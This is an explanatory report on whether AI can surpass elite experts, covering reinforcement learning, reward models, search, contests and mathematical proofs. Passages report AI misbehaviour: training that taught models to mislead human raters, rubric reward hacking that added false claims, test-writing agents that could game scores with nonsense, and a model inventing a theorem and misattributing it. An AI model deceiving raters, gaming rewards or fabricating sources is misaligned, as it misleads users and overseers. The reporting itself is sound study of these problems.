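The difficulty probably grows near the top of a field, where there are few people whose work can be pooled and their remaining mistakes are on the hardest problems. A rating of 1,500 is also far below master strength. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

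### What the training data must contain

A model can also outdo its sources without taking a vote among them. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can outdo its sources. They tested these with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places, so that the model could not already know the facts.

| Route | What the data need | Result |
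|---|---|---|
| Denoising: outvote scattered errors | Experts whose errors differ | With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right |
| Selection: follow whoever knows the subject | Experts who write mostly about what they know | Nearly all right with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts |
| Generalisation: combine facts from different experts | Many examples of facts being combined | 34% right on questions that no single expert could answer, against 20% for a simple shortcut |

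The first result was possible because the experts were wrong in different ways. Most of them were wrong about any given fact, but the true answer still got more votes than any one false answer.

Selection works even when most people share a misconception, provided that they mostly keep quiet about it. For two experts, a and b, a necessary condition is

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where r is how well each of them answers a question, g is each one's share of what they write about it, and E is the average over questions. On average, the one who knows more about a question must write more about it. That is plausible for cryptography or constitutional law. It is less plausible for skills that the best practitioners seldom write down, such as how to rescue a failing negotiation.

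The leading models are ahead of people on scientific knowledge because they recall so broadly, and selection probably explains much of that breadth. A model that has learned from each specialist's writing can beat all of them on a broad exam without beating any of them in their own specialty.

Generalisation was the hardest of the three. One expert might know which town a painter was born in, and another might know which river runs through that town, but neither could name the river at the painter's birthplace. The model's accuracy on such questions rose steadily as the training data included more examples of combined facts, and it passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues did not study whether a model could discover a skill that nobody in the data has, and there is no obvious way to learn such a skill by imitation.

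### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning makes discovery possible because the model learns from the results of its attempts. On a checkable task, one whose result a computer can test reliably and with little computation, training repeats four steps.

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
2. A checker gives each attempt a score, such as 1 if the final answer is right or the program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
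3. The training software compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.

*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the comparison in a common version of the method:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

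If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Rarer successes get larger advantages. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

None of these steps needs a human solution. For many maths problems, somebody must know the final answer to check the model's, but a program can be tested, and a formal proof checked, even if nobody could have written it. Training is therefore limited by which solutions the checker can verify and which ones the model finds in its attempts.

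AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human Go player by playing against itself. This gave it an opponent of its own strength, so it won about half its games and nearly always had something to learn. Language models have no automatic supply of problems at the right level of difficulty, so developers have to find or create them.

A checker can also reward the wrong thing. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct final answers does not ensure that a model's written reasoning supports its answer, or that the model relied on that reasoning. A checker for formal proofs avoids the first of these failures because it examines every step. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, ran into a related difficulty when they had an AI agent write test problems that other models would find hard. Impossible problems and hard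 ones both produce low scores, so an agent judged only on low scores could succeed by writing nonsense. They had to add an AI reviewer to judge whether the problems were correct, feasible and useful, which is much harder to check.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or makes them better at using those they have. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right.

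The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and maths problems, an original model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain the result, because when Yue and colleagues read the original model's successful attempts at 25 problems it rarely solved, they found sound reasoning for 24.

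On this account, training makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but the model loses some of the rarer ones. Yue and colleagues found that a model's coverage did grow when it learned from solutions written by a stronger model, but this doesn't explain where the stronger model got its ability.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a clear counterexample in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles about sorting robots in a factory, using a programming language they had invented. A small model failed every puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because every attempt scored zero. So they first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and then switched to all-or-nothing scoring. For about 450 further rounds of training, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose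 sharply, and by the end it solved all of them.

Yue and colleagues had therefore found a limit of particular models and training methods, and a different method could get past it. But Sun and colleagues also found that their trained models, which coped with harder versions of familiar problems and with some new combinations, still did badly when a problem needed a different kind of idea. *OMEGA* (2025), Sun's earlier work on maths, found that success on such problems stayed near zero in most settings.

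The evidence on combining skills is more encouraging, because models seem able to learn to do it, though they usually need practice. In *OMEGA*, models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second used the answer to the first, and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model's score rose from 40% to 69%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on, and arrangements of steps they had not seen.

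Simple arithmetic reconciles some of these results. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds new chains of reasoning by improving the separate steps. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. It will get all 20 right about once in 27,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem 36% of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, and whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition.

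In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards from the start, backwards from the result, or both, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on longer puzzles. Models taught only one method levelled off at about 50–60% accuracy. A model taught both learned which method suited which puzzles and passed 95%, but it did not develop a third method.

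Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that training raised a small model's success rate on 120 competition maths problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the original model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%.

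Training seems to do more than make the original model's most likely solutions even more likely, because when Zhang, Lu and colleagues did that directly, it brought no gain on these problems. The original model could evidently write most of a good solution but went wrong at a few important points. Choosing well at those points is a real skill, even if the choices make up a small part of the text. Human experts may differ from one another in much the same way.

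Most of these experiments used small models and relatively short training, so they are weak evidence about how far the leading systems can go. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a larger test, which trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 expert-written programming tasks. The model's scores on six outside benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. On the hardest benchmark, where each task is a software build lasting several hours, it solved 5 tasks in 20, up from 1.

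The dispute also matters less than it may seem for whether AI has a ceiling. If a model occasionally finds solutions that no person has found, reinforcement learning only has to make those successes common for the model to beat the best people. AI has now proved theorems that generations of mathematicians failed to prove, so whatever reinforcement learning adds, it does not limit AI to the human level where answers can be checked reliably.

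### Work without a reliable check

No program can test whether a legal strategy is wise or an essay is profound. For such work, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better. They train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then use its scores in place of a program's test results. How good the system can become then depends on how good an answer the raters can recognise.

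Raters can judge work they couldn't produce themselves, just as many readers can tell a good novel from a mediocre one without being able to write either. Many raters together can also judge better than any one of them, because their individual errors tend to cancel out. Training on human ratings can therefore take a model beyond the raters' own level. But if none of the raters can see why one answer is better, the model gets no reward for giving it. And if they share a preference for confident or lengthy answers, adding more raters only makes that preference more certain to decide the ratings.

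A rater's mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive this from the standard formula for the result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, an answer that scores 1 gains about 148 times as much weight as one that scores 0.5, so the result depends heavily on which answers get the top scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated that a grader who ranks the top tenth of answers correctly and misjudges the rest can still train a model almost perfectly, but one who puts the best answers in the wrong order will ruin it if training goes on long enough.

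This gives the first group of forecasters a specific reason to expect a ceiling. Raters who cannot tell excellent work from good work will train a model to meet their own standard of good, then either stop improving it or push it in the wrong direction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that when raters were short of time, training on their ratings made answers more convincing but barely more correct.

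Developers can try to make the grading better at distinguishing between good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had an AI model write a rubric (a list of marking criteria) for each question, then refine it by comparing answers that were already very good. In health, a model trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, up from 21.7% with the first drafts. The same AI model wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so those figures are less convincing. But the trained model's score on a benchmark with criteria from medical experts also rose, from 0.30 to 0.35.

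Rubrics also have weaknesses, because it is easier to list what a good answer should include than everything it should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rubrics in which 90.2% of the marks were for including something. After training, the model met 42.5% of those criteria, up from 27.6%, but it did slightly worse on the criteria about what to leave out. Its answers also became longer and contained more false claims, although the study did not establish that the rubrics caused this.

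Another approach is to recruit better judges. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues argue that non-specialists cannot reliably assess medical advice or the analysis of a geopolitical crisis. They interviewed senior practitioners, turned their reasoning into written standards, and built AI judges to apply them. In a test on news reporting, these judges agreed with experts about the quality of sources much more often than leading AI models did without the standards. Most of the researchers work for Forum AI, the company that developed the method, so they have an interest in the result.

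The method treats the experts' agreed verdict as the right answer. If an AI judge noticed something the experts had all missed, the test would count that as a mistake. Such a judge could help train a model to the level of good experts, and perhaps beyond the typical one, but there is no clear way for it to take the model beyond what the experts can recognise.

AI might avoid this limit if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the kind of prompt and the kind of reward.

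| Training | Maths test (MATH500) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Maths problems with a checker | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

The second score is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Training on maths clearly helped with open-ended requests, but less than half as much as training on conversation did. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring 30.3%. But the model trained only on conversation did about as well on the maths test as the one trained on maths.

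Yin and colleagues show that some skill carries over, at least in a model of this size. The comparison may exaggerate the reward model's advantage, because the AI judge could favor the same kinds of answers. AlpacaEval 2 also consists mostly of everyday requests, for which a competent answer is usually enough, so these results do not show that either kind of training can produce the work of a first-rate barrister or strategist.

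## Can speed and repeated attempts replace talent?

An AI that does worse than an elite expert on a single attempt may still do better by making a thousand attempts while the expert makes one. This works only if at least one attempt succeeds and a person or program can pick it out from the failures.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

Suppose each attempt at a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is right, is whatever remains:

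coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 63% |
| 1% | 500 | 99% |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 1% |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 63% |

An AI that solves a certain kind of problem 1% of the time, but can try 100 times, is therefore more likely to succeed than an expert who solves it half the time. The AI doesn't have to take longer, because 100 copies can work at once. But if its chance of success is one in a million on each attempt, even 10,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail.

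In practice, a model's chance of success varies greatly from problem to problem, so repeated attempts help less than the formula might suggest. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Its chance must have been well below 1% on most of the 44% it never solved. The share of problems solved also tended to rise by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, so each gain took about ten times as many attempts as the one before.

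Much work has no single right answer and is judged as better or worse. For this work, best-of-k (making k attempts and keeping the best) matters more than coverage. If the quality of a model's attempts follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the model's average and the best of 10,000 about 3.9, so making a hundred times as many attempts adds only about 1.4.

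Suppose the quality of an AI's attempts follows a normal curve, and an elite expert's usual work is three standard deviations above the AI's average. The AI has an even chance of matching that work within about 500 attempts. If the expert is five standard deviations above, the AI needs about 2.4 million. Raising the AI's average by two standard deviations, which narrows the gap from five to three, therefore helps as much as making nearly 5,000 times as many attempts. These figures probably overstate the AI's chances, because if a model lacks an idea that the best work depends on, it may never reach that level however many attempts it makes.

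### Recognising the right attempt

A right answer among many attempts is useful only to someone who can tell which one it is. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 attempts, the checker would pass all 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted answers would be right. Making more attempts would not change that share. If the checker passed just one wrong answer in a million, 99.9% of the accepted answers would be right.

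*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed that an imperfect checker limits accuracy, however much computing is used. On two sets of programming exercises with incomplete tests, weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed, and no number of attempts would have let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model. When the researchers counted the harm done by wrong answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Better tests would raise the limit on accuracy, but someone would have to write them. *AI as Normal Technology*, by two of the same researchers, argues that few real tasks reward massive calculation.

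Without an automatic checker, the usual substitutes are a majority vote or a reward model. In *Large Language Monkeys*, both stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

When scores are noisy, the highest-scoring attempt may just be the luckiest. If luck varies as much as true quality does, the best-scoring of 100 attempts will have a true quality about 1.8 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.5 if the scores were perfect. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports this problem in automated searches for the best way to combine several model calls on competition maths problems. The winning designs had scored well partly through luck, and on new problems they did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer.

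Formal mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so a wrong proof has almost no chance of passing. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intended.

### Evolving programs

Repeated attempts achieve more when later ones build on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 Google DeepMind system, does this with computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the procedure.

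1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate program.
2. The system takes some programs from its database and puts them into a prompt for a language model.
3. The model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each one.
5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop starts again. To avoid settling on one idea too early, the system also keeps programs that differ from the current leaders.

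In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most involved finding an object with some extreme property, such as the tightest packing of shapes. The researchers mostly had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for the object. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, so one slow call to a language model could start a fast search through millions of candidates. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the problems and beat it on several.

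They also measured how far more calls can make up for a weaker model. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, but each call cost so much less that the whole search came to a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Running 20 searches in parallel was much faster than running two, but used more calls in total.

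Evolutionary search may matter less than it seems. Gideoni and colleagues tested three methods, with $20 each, on nine problems that AlphaEvolve had tackled. One was ShinkaEvolve, an openly available system of the same type. The simplest method asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best. It equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and a variant that showed the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did so on six. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent attempts could often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens.

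How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, an inequality for which lower numbers are better, every method improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the result by about twenty times as much as the search had. In another test, ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in all three runs when the prompt included expert hints, and in one of three without them.

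The simple methods fell far short of AlphaEvolve on one problem, which was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central one in 11 dimensions, with all of them touching it. The simple methods reached 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve reached 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

Setting up such a search takes human skill. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours per problem, but their team included Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

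### When both sides have more time

If AI's advantage is speed, people should do relatively better when everyone has longer. That happened on RE-Bench in 2024, when AI agents were far ahead of human experts after two hours and far behind after 32. The benchmark is now too easy to repeat that comparison. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page lists pass rates on its seven tasks, including about 1% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Pass rates don't show whether AI or human experts would do better over 32 hours today. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had also become too easy for Opus 4.6, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate research.

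More than 1,000 applicants have taken a hiring test at Anthropic in which they try to make a program run in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated chip. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026), by the engineer who created the test, lists the cycle counts that Anthropic's own models achieved.

| Model | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
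| Claude Opus 4.5 | A casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with improved software around it | Many hours | 1,363 |

The best human result in two hours was about 1,790, from someone who made heavy use of an earlier Claude model. With unlimited time, the best human was still well ahead of every result in the table.

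Extra time made up for only some of the differences between models. Sonnet 4.5, a cheaper model, slightly beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result by working much longer. But Opus 4 did worse after many hours than Opus 4.5 did in a casual session. Returns also diminished. Opus 4.5's cycle count fell by only 6% between 2 hours and 11.5 hours.

In one session, Opus 4.5 stopped early because it had wrongly concluded, as most human applicants do, that the chip's memory allowed no faster solution. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found the trick it had missed. It had the skill to find the trick but needed to know that a faster solution existed.

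Hume's results date from January 2026, and stronger models have come out since. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three AI research tasks that would each take a human expert more than 40 hours. Humans may therefore no longer lead on the hiring test.

AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, runs heuristic contests on problems with no known perfect solution, such as production planning. Contestants write programs and keep improving their scores until time runs out. In the 2025 world final, an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, then overtook it and won by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*.

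That December, an agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour AtCoder contest against 804 people. It made 4,773 calls to language models, at a total cost of about $1,300. Hiroomi Nochide, who set the problem, had expected it to require a kind of insight that language models lack. The agent's logs did not show that insight, but the agent had tried a vast number of variations in promising directions and found a method he had not anticipated. He thought that people still reasoned more accurately about part of the problem. The agent's rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th.

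OpenAI's system easily won the two-day AtCoder world final in 2026, even though the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). If that is right, the AI's lead still came partly from speed. The system could not win by submitting a huge number of attempts, because contestants had to wait five minutes between submissions, according to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) page.

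In the algorithm division the next day, where answers are either right or wrong, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in seven hours, including two that no human finalist solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system failed several times on two unusually hard problems before solving one after about three hours and the other later. It had usually finished problems from earlier contests within an hour.

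### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Those contests last days at most. In September 2026 OpenAI tried the same approach on a question mathematicians had worked on for about 90 years. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. Nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

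OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its system proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the prize problems that were still open. Some groups of agents tried to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. Agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group.

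Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Its researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

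The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens. That is 13 million per agent, or roughly the length of a hundred books. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours, they would have worked as many hours as 440 people do in a year. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the tokens for the entire effort, including the other problems, would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

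The agents built on earlier human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. They build a singularity by layering infinitely many well-behaved solutions. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with a rough outside force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one.

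Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, had taken up this approach with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. In August they solved the Euler problem with a smooth force. They announced the result earlier than planned, about 12 hours before OpenAI published its proof, because word of their progress had reached the company. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career* reports that Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had used the smooth-force route, because hardly anyone else was working on it. He did not accuse the company of taking the work, but asked whether its model had learned from what the pair had typed into its tools.

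OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its release. It acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with an outside force, and noted that its own Euler result needs no such force. It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. In a dispute over authorship, Bubeck denied trying to deprive Alpöge of credit but apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

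Even if OpenAI's account is complete, the search benefited from more than the model's ability. The agents could read years of work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and the rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars that week. The rumour was partly wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes. Tao, whom Willison quotes, warned that a mere rumour can now set off a huge AI effort to finish a problem before the original researchers can, so mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas.

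### Brute force or guided search

Repeated attempts can find a proof only if the model's guesses are already very good, because there are far too many possible proofs to try them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 possible strings of just three tokens, and the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would not have covered even those. The search is therefore not brute force in the literal sense of trying every possibility, though a sceptic might call it that and say that it differs in kind from what a great mathematician does.

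Tao similarly concluded that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge found with Claude was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force" (quoted in benn, *Brute intelligence*).

Older search systems needed far more attempts. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from small language models, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands from better ones. *The Little Scientist* (2026) describes an agent that forms a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next one. The agent reached a top-ranked result with 2,100 model calls, whereas FunSearch generated 2,000,000 programs for a single mathematical problem. The two systems had different tasks, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Such an agent also gains less from thousands of parallel copies, because each test depends on the last.

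However, guidance from a language model does not always help. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared ways of finding codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Purely random search did badly, and ten times as many attempts improved its result only by a factor of 1.7. But a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters candidates without a language model, did 47% better than the model-guided search on one measure of the codes, with about a fifteenth of the evaluations. The comparison was not entirely fair, because the model-guided search had relied on inflated scores. The language model did propose treating the code's two variables separately, which simple random edits to a program could not have produced.

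"Brute force" partly describes Sakana AI's contest win, where a great many trials made up for weaker insight, but it doesn't describe the Navier–Stokes proof well. Both methods can work because coverage depends on both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds. An AI with a thousandth of an expert's chance per attempt can catch up through repetition, but one with a billionth cannot until its guesses improve.

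### Where more attempts stop helping

In all these successes, attempts were cheap and feedback was quick. When attempts are slow and expensive, choosing good experiments matters more than thinking quickly. Suppose each attempt needs a laboratory experiment that takes a week and costs $10,000. Ten thousand attempts would cost $100 million, and 100 laboratories working in parallel would need almost two years. An expert who needs only 20 experiments would finish in 20 weeks, even working alone and running them one at a time.

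Some work also has to be done in sequence. If each trial in a drug programme depends on the results of the one before, five two-year trials take ten years, however many agents analyse the results. Extra agents can improve the decisions between trials, but they cannot make patients respond sooner.

A useful question, from the discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, is whether an unlimited supply of people could do a job if each of them worked on it for only a few hours. They may well be able to write a large program with thorough tests, because each person can fix one failure and move on. That would explain why AI can finish some software projects that would take a person months, even though it does worse on shorter tasks that are harder to divide. They couldn't run a company through a merger, because nobody who arrived for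 an afternoon would know enough about the people involved.

Search can stall even when a score is available. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements to a program produce small improvements in its score. If every attempt scores zero, AlphaEvolve has nothing to build on, and reinforcement learning has the same problem.

Narayanan and Kapoor were too restrictive if they meant that search helps with little besides games. AI systems that use search now beat elite programmers in contests and have solved a famous problem in mathematics. But their doubt still applies to most of what executives, diplomats and senior doctors do, because nobody in those jobs can make thousands of attempts or quickly tell which one worked.

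## Mathematics: a field where AI passed the elite

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where human experts were expected to stay ahead of AI but did not. In June 2026, a careful test seemed to show that the best mathematicians were still ahead. By December, AI systems, some guided by experts, had settled about a third of the most-discussed open problems in mathematics.

### The First Proof test

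*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round of First Proof, a project in which research mathematicians set problems for AI. The organisers collected ten problems from mathematicians who had met and solved them in their own research but had not published the answers. Each solution had to fit on eight pages and use some non-standard idea. In preliminary trials, several leading public models had 30 minutes for each candidate problem, and none solved any of the ten in the final set. The organisers dropped two other candidates because AI had found a short route to the answer through published work. The final set therefore leaned towards problems that were hard for AI.

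Four systems then had 24 hours to answer without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The others were harnesses, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Thirty specialists refereed the answers as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written them. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, routine enough that the referee would not need to see them.

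| System | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | $1,014 |

Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil lost one problem to a technical fault, and Momus's developers said that software errors had spoiled its run.

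The press mostly called this a human win. Nature reported that the models fell short of top mathematicians at problem-solving. Howlett's (2026) headline was *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, and Husain's (2026) was *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*.

But no mathematician sat the test. People scored ten out of ten only because the organisers chose problems that had already been solved, each by a different set of specialists who worked on their own subject for as long as they needed. An expert on knots probably could not have solved the problem on von Neumann algebras, and it is doubtful that any single mathematician could have solved six of the ten in a day. The test did show that AI could not yet match every specialist at their own speciality.

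The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four or five months on a problem about lattices, and two systems solved it essentially flawlessly. Larry Guth's geometry problem had taken about two weeks of part-time work, but no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro invented a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove, attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth, and deduced the answer from it. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from anything in the literature but not necessarily harder, according to a Chinese report on the test by 王 (2026), *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*.

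The successes partly support Williams. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused even the proof's labels without citing it. But on a problem about random heat flow, ProofCouncil found a different argument from the one that took the problem's contributors four to five weeks to develop, and proved a somewhat stronger result along the way.

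The organisers also excluded the strongest systems by testing only models that the public could use. Husain notes that the test left out Google's Aletheia, which is built for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Howlett reports that in an informal round in February, companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models.

The June results, which had been read as a human win, were soon out of date. In October the project set ten new problems, with solutions of up to 12 pages, and First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil had solved nine. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, for $36, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none, so only a handful of systems from the leading companies had caught up with the specialists.

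### Hundreds of open problems

The First Proof problems all had known answers, but over the summer AI also began to settle open questions. In July it refuted the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems. The model's tokens for all ten would have cost about $2,000. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

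Some of the best mathematicians changed their minds about AI during these months. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal in 2022. In an interview published in December 2025, he saw little use for AI beyond writing and transcription. By August 2026, he reported that leading models surpassed him on some tasks.

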